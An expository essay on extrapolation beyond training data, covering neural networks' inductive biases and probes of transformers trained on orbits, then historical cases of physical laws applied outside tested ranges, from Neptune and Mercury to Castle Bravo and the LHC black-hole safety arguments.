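Developers can try to reduce D by training a network on unlabelled examples from the new conditions, so that it represents new and old inputs similarly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this may help, but that whether the match is correct depends on the labels. If training matches the new wolves with the old dogs, D shrinks but λ grows.

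The bound holds for every classifier in the class, even those that training is unlikely to produce. A more informative prediction must depend on which functions training produces.

### Networks that continue in straight lines

Many networks use a component called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a bend. A network that adds up many of these units has a graph made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. No unit switches beyond the outermost bend, so the graph continues in a straight line from there.

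We can't tell from this how far out the last bend lies. Xu and colleagues proved that, for very wide two-layer networks under an idealised form of training, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. They then trained ordinary networks of different depths and widths. Straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), so these networks straightened out almost as soon as the data ended.

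Suppose such a network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3, fits them well, and continues with the slope it has at the edge. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so beyond 3 the network follows the tangent 6x − 9.

| x | Tangent, 6x − 9 | True value, x² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| 10 | 51 | 100 | 49 |

The error is (x − 3)², the square of the distance from the edge of the data.

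In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on this problem with other kinds of unit. One network used GELUs, a smoothed relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. Far from the data its slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Another used sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, and its predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both networks fitted the training range almost exactly, but the shape of their units, rather than that of x², determined their predictions outside it.

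More data from the same range would not have helped outside it. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points between −3 and 3 from 5 to 150, the error of a small ReLU network within that range fell from about 0.40 to 0.05. The network had about the same number of bends, in better places, and could still only continue in a straight line beyond the last one.

Some networks' predictions level off instead of continuing in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight sets of shifted data, in which the predictions of networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single guess for all the training data. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to features such as outputs that must be probabilities, which cannot grow without limit. They consider levelling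 off more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an absurd one.

A ReLU network's inductive bias helps when the true rule is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same idealised training, a two-layer network converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the amount of data grows, provided that the data extend in every direction from the origin. Five loads between 1 and 5 would not meet this condition, since none is negative. When the researchers held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, the networks' errors outside the range became much larger. They suggest that misleading correlations do similar harm. For example, if every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, the data lack some combinations of animal and background.

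Rocha and colleagues extend the point to rules with bends. A ReLU network can learn the absolute value of x from a range that includes the bend at zero and continue it correctly to any distance. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three teeth it will not produce the other forty-seven. To continue a rule correctly, the network must therefore be able to represent it exactly, and the training data must include every bend.

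### Structure that people build in

Designers can help a network extrapolate a curved rule by building the curved part in, so that training has to supply only a straight one. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. One task was to find the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard algorithm does this by repeating one step for every town u:

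distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

If one neighbour is 3 km away with a further 4 km of road to the destination, and another is 5 km away with a further 1 km, the shortest route is the smaller of 7 and 6 km. Calculating this takes addition, which is linear, and a minimum, which is not. When researchers built the minimum into the network, the learned part only had to add, and the network did well on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths. Networks that summed the neighbours' contributions did worse because their learned parts had to approximate the minimum. The design mattered much less within the training range, so tests there would have revealed little of this difference.

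Another task was to predict how several bodies move under gravity. A network given the masses and positions extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by its displacement from the other and divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity adds no information, because it can be calculated from the original inputs. The network extrapolated better because the researchers already knew Newton's law and used it to choose an input that left only a sum to learn.

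Engineers often go further and write the known equations into the model. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives the example of a bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow. Fixed equations track the mass of each substance, while a learned component supplies the cells' growth rate from concentration and temperature. At an untested temperature, the predictions will still conserve mass, but the growth rate, and so the yield, may be wrong.

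Symmetry provides the same sort of partial guarantee. Suppose a network predicts the strength of the sun's pull on a planet from only the distance between them. Its prediction cannot depend on direction, so it is the same for a planet in a direction missing from the data as for one at the same distance in a familiar direction. The guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar distances. Rocha and colleagues generalise this into a rule that a prediction is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to calculate it. For instance, a network designed to conserve energy can do so exactly and still predict the wrong path.

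An assumption about causes can also help a network predict beyond its training data. Suppose that grass appears in 90% of one farm's cow photographs and 60% of another's, while a cow's shape is equally informative at both. A method that keeps only the features whose link to the label stays the same across farms should drop the grass and keep the shape. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to a wider effective training range, because the network can ignore changes in everything else. But such methods find the right features only under certain conditions. If grass appeared in the same share of cow photographs at every farm, the data would give no reason to drop it. The user must also assume that the links that stayed the same across the training farms will hold in a new setting, such as a beach.

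Rocha and colleagues argue that all such repairs work because a person supplied the right structure. They conclude that a model generalises outside its training data only if its representation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This is plausible for predictions that must be exact at any distance, but many uses can tolerate some error. The tangent to x² at x = 3 has the wrong structure, yet its error at x = 3.1 is only 0.01. A user who knows how fast the slope can change can work out how far from x = 3 to trust the tangent.

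### Assumptions that narrow the possible continuations

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) provides a way to measure how much such an assumption constrains extrapolation. It defines the extrapolation uncertainty at a distance δ as the largest possible disagreement, within δ of the training range, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere in that range.

Suppose we know that a spring's stretch equals the load everywhere from 1 to 5. If we also know that the rule is linear, we can be certain that the stretch equals the load at every other load too. If we know only that the slope never exceeds 2 in size, the stretch must lie between 3 and 7 at a load of 6, and between −5 and 15 at a load of 10. In general, the range of possible stretches has width 2Lδ, where L is the limit on the size of the slope and δ is how far the load is above 5. If we know only that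 stretch never decreases as the load grows, the stretch at any load above 5 could be any value from 5 upwards.

Pfister and Bühlmann, in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024), take the limit on the slope from the data by assuming that the function is no more extreme outside the observed range than within it. This gives upper and lower bounds for each prediction, which are equal inside the range and can differ outside it.

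The prediction then depends on which property of the function we assume will stay within the range seen in the data. Between −3 and 3, the slope of x² varies from −6 to 6 and changes at a constant rate of 2. The data are therefore consistent with assuming either that the slope stays within those limits or that it keeps changing at that rate. Under the first assumption, the value at 6 lies between −9 and 27, which excludes the true value of 36. Under the second, the only possible continuation is x² itself.

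Shen and Meinshausen found that random variation can sometimes supply information about what lies beyond the data. Suppose that a machine set to a load of 5 really applies anything from 4 to 6, varying from trial to trial, and that the spring responds exactly. Some of the readings at a setting of 5 then show how the spring behaves at 6. If the machine is exact and the ruler is unreliable, every reading reflects a load within the range, and none of them reveals anything about 6. With X for the setting, Y for the reading and η for the random variation, the two cases are:

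unreliable machine: Y = g(X + η)

unreliable ruler: Y = g(X) + η

To use this information, a method must work out how much the load varies, which it can't do from the average reading at each setting. The researchers' method, engression, fits the whole distribution of readings. The researchers prove that if the variation enters before g and can be arbitrarily large, and g is smooth and always increasing, then only one continuation fits. If the variation enters after g, the same assumptions leave the uncertainty infinite. If the load varied by at most 1, the readings would give direct evidence only up to a load of 6.

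The data provide a partial check on where the variation enters. If it affects the load, the readings should spread out more where the curve is steeper. In the simple curved models that Shen and Meinshausen analysed, engression reverts to a straight line when its assumption is false.

They also tried engression on air pollution data, predicting one pollutant from another after training on the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's readings. They trained networks with three to nine layers, ten times each. Standard training and engression both fitted the training range well. Beyond it, the standard networks' predictions scattered widely, while engression's stayed close to the data for some distance and then departed from them moderately.

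### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In the examples so far, the researchers knew the rule they wanted the network to continue. With a large transformer trained on complicated data, it is harder to tell which rule its inductive bias favours. Vafa and colleagues studied this with planetary motion, where the correct rule is known. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

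The researchers simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a solar system with one star and up to ten planets, and left out the small forces between planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stood still.

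To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics or merely the look of orbits, Vafa and colleagues devised what they call an inductive bias probe. It examines how the network learns something new from very few examples, when many continuations are possible and its preferences decide between them. In Newton's mechanics, the positions, velocities and masses at one moment, together called the state, determine all later motion. The probe has five steps:

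1. Choose a simple quantity that depends only on the state.
2. Train a copy of the network further, a step known as fine-tuning, to predict this quantity from 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. For pairs of sequences, compare how similar the predictions are across the repetitions with how similar they are for a model that receives the state directly.

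A network that organises orbits by their state should give similar predictions for similar states. This network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Training on pairs of bodies with comparable masses did not improve the result.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, and its predictions were poor. To see what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One formula, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple model that received the true state.

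Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This may be too literal, because the samples were random selections from one pool and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Perhaps no short formula fits those predictions, and the search program returned a different poorly fitting one for each sample. Either way, the network did not use a single simple law to extend the few known forces.

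The same team's experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn just enough to make their predictions. A transformer trained on game records to predict moves had a legal move as its top choice 99.9% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong yet allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Predicting moves requires only enough of the board to know which moves are legal. Predicting the next point of an orbit may likewise require only enough of the mechanics to continue the curve.

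### What changed when the inductive bias changed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why Newton's law had not emerged and made three changes to the training.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each position coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own set of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues started by checking the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared in its internal map as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network could not calculate a planet's distance, let alone the force on it, without locating the planet accurately, they supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

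This let small errors build up when the network used its own predictions as inputs, so the predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew away. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, the network predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins.

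The change that brought out forces was to shorten the network's memory from 100 positions to two. In Newton's mechanics, for a short time step Δt and an acceleration a:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

The terms before a(Δt)² continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and a(Δt)² adds the effect of the force. A network that receives only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration a, while one that receives 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position from it.

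Liu and colleagues then checked which quantities they could read from the networks' activations with a linear formula. The table gives the R² of the best formula.

| Positions in memory | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short memory thus favoured Newton's description and the long one Kepler's. The network with the long memory also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues explain by its greater resistance to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by their past accuracy would therefore have picked the one without the precise force.

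These results do not show that the network discovered Newton's law. The researchers knew which quantities to look for, and the network never output a law. Finding the force in its activations does not prove that the network uses it, and the researchers did not disable it to check. They also used a simpler problem, with one planet and a star whose mass was the same in every example, so the planet's acceleration depended only on its position. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's location and velocity but not its star's mass, so a memory of two positions would not have been enough in the earlier experiment, where that mass varied. The right inductive bias again depended on what the designers knew about the data.

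### Whether predicting new orbits requires the law

Vafa and colleagues' network failed the inductive bias probe but still predicted the orbits of unseen solar systems very accurately. Those systems came from the same simulation as the training data, so they were new cases within the tested range. Planets in that simulation do not attract each other, so every orbit is an ellipse, and a network that continues ellipses can predict them as well as one that calculates forces.

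The two rules would give different predictions in other conditions, such as when two heavy planets pass close to each other or a spacecraft fires its engine. The path would then leave the ellipse, and a network that continued ellipses would be wrong however many planets it had tracked. A network that calculated forces would at least have the right starting point. Liu and colleagues expect this advantage but call it speculation and did not test it.

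The probe is more directly relevant to adapting a network to a new task. In the Othello experiments, networks with better probe scores also tended to do better when fine-tuned to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. The correlations ranged from about 0.5 to 0.97, depending on the question. But a poor result may reflect the fine-tuning as well as the network. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten of its force values, without saying that they were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data almost certainly included Newton's law many times. A model can evidently have information about a law without applying it to a new problem.

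Even if a network passed the probe, it could represent force accurately over the distances in its data and wrongly beyond them. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, no planet could be more than 3.6 units from its star. If a network continued the 1/r² curve along its tangent from there, its predicted force would reach zero at 5.4 units, and beyond that the star would push planets away. The R² of 0.999 could not rule this out, because it describes only the distances in the simulation.

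## Physical laws used outside the domain where they were tested

The rule in a physical law is explicit, so the main doubt about using it in new conditions is whether it still holds there. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to make both the best-known successful prediction of this kind, the planet Neptune, and the best-known failed one, a planet called Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit.

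### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus was more than an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) from the position predicted from Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. It was the most distant planet then known, about 19 times as far from the sun as the earth is, so the law might have been slightly wrong at such distances. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier and the English mathematician John Couch Adams each assumed that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and used the discrepancies to calculate where that planet was. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched near the position Le Verrier had predicted, using a telescope at the Berlin observatory, and found Neptune within a degree of it.

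Le Verrier also studied Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, moves slowly around the sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. After allowing for their pull, Le Verrier could not explain 38 arcseconds of this motion a century, according to *New effective theories of gravitation and their phenomenological consequences* (2021). The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the extra motion would take about three million years to complete one turn.

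The discovery of Neptune encouraged Le Verrier to propose another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, and several astronomers reported seeing it. *When effective theories predict* (Wells, 2011) recounts that by the 1890s most astronomers had concluded that no such planet existed. Even in 1910, Newcomb preferred to explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by scattered matter near the sun rather than by a change in Newton's law.

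Le Verrier was generalising about methods as well as planets. Looking for unseen matter had worked once, so he expected it to work again. Hetzroni, in *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, argues that generalisations about methods face the problem Goodman illustrated with green and grue emeralds, because any past success fits several descriptions. Neptune's discovery supports the rule "when a planet departs from its predicted orbit, look for unseen matter", but it supports the rule "when a slow, distant planet departs from its predicted orbit, look for unseen matter" equally well. Only the first rule applies to Mercury, the fastest planet and the closest to the sun, and in 1859 nobody had a good reason to prefer the second.

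A century earlier, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut had made the opposite mistake by wrongly blaming the law. His calculation of the moon's orbit disagreed with observation, so he proposed adding a small term to Newton's force, but he later found that the discrepancy came from his own calculation. A missing planet, a wrong law and a miscalculation had caused the three discrepancies, and physicists could not tell the cause from the discrepancy alone. They face a similar problem today, because some observations of galaxies and of the universe's expansion do not fit the current theory of gravity and the known kinds of matter, and either one could be incomplete.

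### The size of Newton's error

Albert Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915. In this theory, a planet's perihelion advances on every orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass and c is the speed of light. The average of the planet's smallest and largest distances from the sun is a, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury, the calculation goes as follows:

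1. GM/c² is 1.477 km, and multiplying by 6π gives 27.8 km.
2. Mercury's a is 0.387 times the earth's distance from the sun and its e is 0.206, so a(1 − e²) is 55.4 million km.
3. Dividing the first length by the second gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit.
4. Mercury takes 0.241 years to complete an orbit, so it completes 415 in a century, which makes 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ radians.
5. A radian is 206,265 arcseconds, so the total is 43.0 arcseconds a century.

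The table compares the formula with the measurements that Wells cites.

| Planet | Predicted extra advance (arcseconds a century) | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.0 | 43.11 ± 0.45 |
| Venus | 8.6 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |

For Uranus the formula gives about 0.002 arcseconds a century, far too little to explain a discrepancy of more than an arcminute. Le Verrier was therefore right to rely on Newton's law for Uranus, although he could not have known how small its error was there.

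The later theory also shows where else Newton's law is safe to use. Its error near a body of mass M depends mainly on GM/(c²r), where r is the distance from the body's centre. At Mercury's distance from the sun, this ratio is about one in 38 million. A typical neutron star is a collapsed star with more mass than the sun in a ball about 24 km across. At its surface the ratio is about 17%, so Newton's law is inaccurate there.

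Astronomers before Einstein did not have this formula. Wells argues that they could still have expected Mercury's perihelion to move, and could even have guessed roughly how fast. In Newton's theory, the energy of attraction between two bodies is proportional to 1/r. The theory's symmetries require the law to be the same in every place, in every direction and at every time, but they permit a correction such as:

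(1/r) × (1 + R/r)

Any correction of this kind, with an unknown length R, moves the perihelion by 2πR/(a(1 − e²)) per orbit, and nothing in the symmetries sets R to zero. Matching Mercury's orbit requires R to be 4.4 km, and the same value gives the right results for Venus and the earth. Wells also considers a correction of (R/r)². With R fitted to Mercury, it predicts 1.4 arcseconds a century for the earth, about three standard errors below the measured value. Data from a few planets are therefore enough to cast doubt on a simple correction of the wrong form.

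Guessing R in advance requires a natural length, and G, the sun's mass M and a speed v combine to give one, GM/v². If v is the speed of light, which astronomers knew to within a few per cent by 1729, the length is 1.5 km and Mercury's extra advance would be 14 arcseconds a century, a third of the true value. That is good for a guess, but it depends on choosing the speed of light. Laplace had suggested that gravity, if it took any time to travel, moved about eight million times faster than light, and using that speed would have made the effect far too small to detect. The symmetries gave astronomers a reason to expect some error in Newton's law, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

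### Theories that come with an error estimate

Physicists have since turned this way of thinking into a general method called effective field theory. An effective theory describes what happens at low energies, or equivalently over long distances. It accounts for everything above some high energy Λ only through small corrections, whose size depends on powers of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the process. A physicist can therefore calculate without knowing what happens above Λ and still estimate the error. Newton's treatment of the planets as points is an early example, as *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) notes. He could ignore their internal makeup because the effects of a planet's shape shrink rapidly as its distance grows relative to its size.

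Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force, from the 1930s, shows how the corrections arise. The weak force causes some kinds of radioactivity, such as the decay of a neutron into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated the four particles as meeting at a single point. In the modern theory, another particle, the W boson, carries the force between them. Its mass M is equivalent to 80 GeV (a GeV, or billion electronvolts, is slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass). The strength of a process that transfers an energy E is then proportional to:

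1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²) × (1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …)

Fermi's theory consists of the 1 in the last bracket. The largest term it omits is E²/M², and M plays the role of Λ.

| Process | Energy (GeV) | Largest omitted term |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of a neutron | 0.0008 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron | 0.106 | 2 in a million |
| Collision | 8 | 1% |
| Collision | 40 | 25% |
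| Collision | 80 | 100% |

Someone who had tested Fermi's theory only on radioactive decays could have used it with little error at ten or a hundred times the energy of those decays, but not at a hundred thousand times.

Before anyone found the W boson, physicists knew that Fermi's theory of the weak interaction had to fail at high energies. In Fermi's equations, the chance that two particles interact rises with their energy, and at a few hundred GeV it would exceed 100%. In 1983, experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson with a mass of about 80 GeV. Fermi's theory therefore failed well below the energy at which its equations give impossible probabilities. An estimate made from a theory's own equations gives only an upper limit on the range where the theory holds.

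The error estimate has two other weaknesses. It assumes that the coefficients of the powers of E/Λ are not unusually large or small. This often works, but the same sort of reasoning gives an energy for empty space more than 50 orders of magnitude above the observed value. A tiny correction can also be important if the simpler theory predicts that nothing happens at all. For example, a free neutron would last forever without the weak force, but it decays after about 15 minutes on average because of that force, even though the force is very feeble at that energy.

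Steven Weinberg proposed that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and all the forces except gravity, is only the first term of such a series. *Effective Field Theories and the Role of Consistency in Theory Choice* (2012) quotes him as expecting some very large mass to make the omitted terms small. Physicists can treat gravity the same way. According to *Gravitons and Pions* (2019), they already have a quantum version of general relativity that is valid at ordinary energies, although they do not know the ultimate theory. At a distance of one metre, the quantum corrections to Newton's law are about one part in 10⁷⁰.

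In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll argues that every effective field theory specifies where it applies, unlike Newton's theory. Physicists have tested the Standard Model and general relativity, together called the Core Theory, at all the energies that matter in everyday life. If an unknown particle affected ordinary matter strongly enough for people to notice, experiments should have detected it. Carroll concludes that the Core Theory will continue to hold for everyday processes, whatever physicists discover at higher energies. The physicist Frank Wilczek similarly notes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that tests of the Core Theory have been far more precise and extreme than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

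If Carroll is right, many predictions in physics that look like extrapolations actually stay within the tested range. A newly synthesised molecule is a new arrangement of matter, but its electrons and nuclei interact at energies that physicists have tested many times. The argument assumes that the framework of quantum field theory holds, including the rule that distant objects do not influence each other instantly. It also applies only to the laws themselves. Nobody can calculate a living cell's behaviour from the Core Theory, so predicting it requires simpler models, which may leave something out.

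### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best estimate of its yield was 6 megatons (six million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as roughly 5 to 6. All three sources give the actual yield as 15 megatons. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

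Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Up to 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected the rest of the lithium, which was lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons, which the fusion reactions produced in large numbers, can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more neutrons, which split more uranium in the bomb's casing. The uranium supplied about 10 megatons of the bomb's 15-megaton yield.

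Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, distinguish three ways a scientific argument can fail. Its theory may be inadequate, its model may apply the theory wrongly or leave something out, or its calculations may contain a mistake. They classify Castle Bravo as a failure of the model. The laws of nuclear physics held, but the designers had left out a lithium-7 reaction that those laws permitted. In the same terms, the wrong predictions for Uranus's orbit came from a faulty model, those for Mercury's orbit from a faulty theory, and Clairaut's for the moon from a faulty calculation.

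The stated range of 4 to 8 megatons did not include the actual yield, presumably because it covered only uncertainties within the designers' model. An estimate in powers of E/Λ would not have helped either, because it limits the effects of unknown physics at much higher energies, and the missing reaction took place at the energies the bomb was designed to produce. The best protection would have been to bombard lithium-7 with fast neutrons in a laboratory and measure the tritium produced.

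A model failure and a theory failure can be hard to tell apart. In the 19th century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. One of his errors was omitting heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. Ord and colleagues point out that the same omission would be a failure of the model today, but in Kelvin's time it was a gap in the theory. Kelvin could not have found it by checking his work more carefully.

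### The safety case for a particle collider

Sometimes people cannot test a prediction by experiment because a bad result would be intolerable. CERN faced this problem before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider, which was designed to collide protons at energies of up to 14,000 GeV. In some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, such collisions could create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected them to vanish at once, but critics asked what would happen if they were stable, became trapped in the Earth and grew.

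Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, replied with several arguments, each of which assumes that the previous one has failed. The first is theoretical. Quantum mechanics implies that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law prevents the decay of a black hole formed from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking's more detailed theory of black hole radiation also predicts rapid decay.

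The next argument uses cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the earth for billions of years. When a proton with energy E strikes a stationary proton of mass m, the useful collision energy is about √(2Em), so a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts matches the collider's collision energy. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays of more than 10²⁰ electronvolts. If such collisions produced anything that could destroy a planet, it should already have done so.

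The earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions does not by itself show that black holes made in a collider would be harmless. In the collider, two beams meet head on, so some products could be slow enough for the earth's gravity to hold them. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so its products travel at almost the speed of light and might pass straight through the earth. Giddings and Mangano show that an electrically charged black hole would lose enough energy to stop inside the earth even at that speed. Most of the black holes should form with a charge, and they would lose it through a quantum process that depends on much the same principles as Hawking's decay. If those principles hold, the black holes decay. Otherwise, they should keep their charge, and the earth's survival shows that they are harmless. The only case these arguments do not cover is a black hole that loses its charge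 but somehow does not decay.

Giddings and Mangano then assume that this odd case is possible. They calculate how fast such a black hole would grow, which depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions begin to affect gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the sun's remaining life to noticeably harm the earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. But astronomers observe such stars that are at least a billion years old. Together, the two arguments cover every possible distance, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

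At each uncertain step, Giddings and Mangano chose the less reassuring assumption, such as the fastest plausible growth in the earth and the slowest in a star. They still needed physics to connect the stars with the earth, but it was mostly well-tested physics about how matter falls towards a mass over long distances. The stars in effect extend the tested range to energies that no laboratory had reached. This extension has limits. When physicists proposed a collider about seven times as powerful, Sokolov and Pshirkov did a new safety analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (2016).

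### The chance that the argument is flawed

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports, however, that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk in Oxford. It objects that a figure so small means little, because the chance that the estimate is wrong must be far greater.

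Ord and colleagues had stated the objection mathematically. Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, and let A be the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report's calculation gives a catastrophe risk of one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and lowering that figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰ would reduce the total by only about 0.1%.

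The chance of a flaw could plausibly be one in 1,000 or higher. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety argument for an earlier American collider, that the risk from an exotic form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

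That argument was flawed because it relied partly on the earth having survived cosmic rays. Nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed earth, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the analysis using evidence about when planets formed, and calculated that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

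This episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss flaws, but also shows why P(X|not A) is the hardest term to judge. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the repaired argument here gave a lower limit than the original. Ord and colleagues calculate how low this term must be for the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, out of a population of 6.5 billion, the risk must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, P(X|not A) must then be below 0.15%. They say that nobody had given a substantial argument for a figure that low. A physicist might reply that destroying the earth requires a very particular series of unlikely events, none of which a mistake in a safety report makes likely. This seems right for most mistakes, but this second argument may also be flawed.

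Someone might also object that the formula would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the report's one in a billion was right, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

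The best remedy is to add independent arguments. If each of three arguments had a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's paper for doing this. But errors in different arguments can have a common cause, such as a mistaken assumption about cosmic rays, just as errors in separately written computer programs can. The collider has since run for years without destroying the earth, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, nobody could have reported it if the earth had been destroyed.

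### Whether success is a sign of truth

Philosophers disagree about why successful theories succeed in these cases. In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. This "no-miracles" argument supports extrapolation, because a theory that correctly describes the hidden causes of past observations should also work in new cases where the same causes operate. For example, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a theory that was wrong about gravity had led Galle to Neptune, a previously unknown planet.

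Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that scientists later abandoned. One held that heat was a fluid called caloric, and another that light travelled through a substance called the ether, but neither substance exists. If so many successful theories turned out to be false, current ones probably will too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

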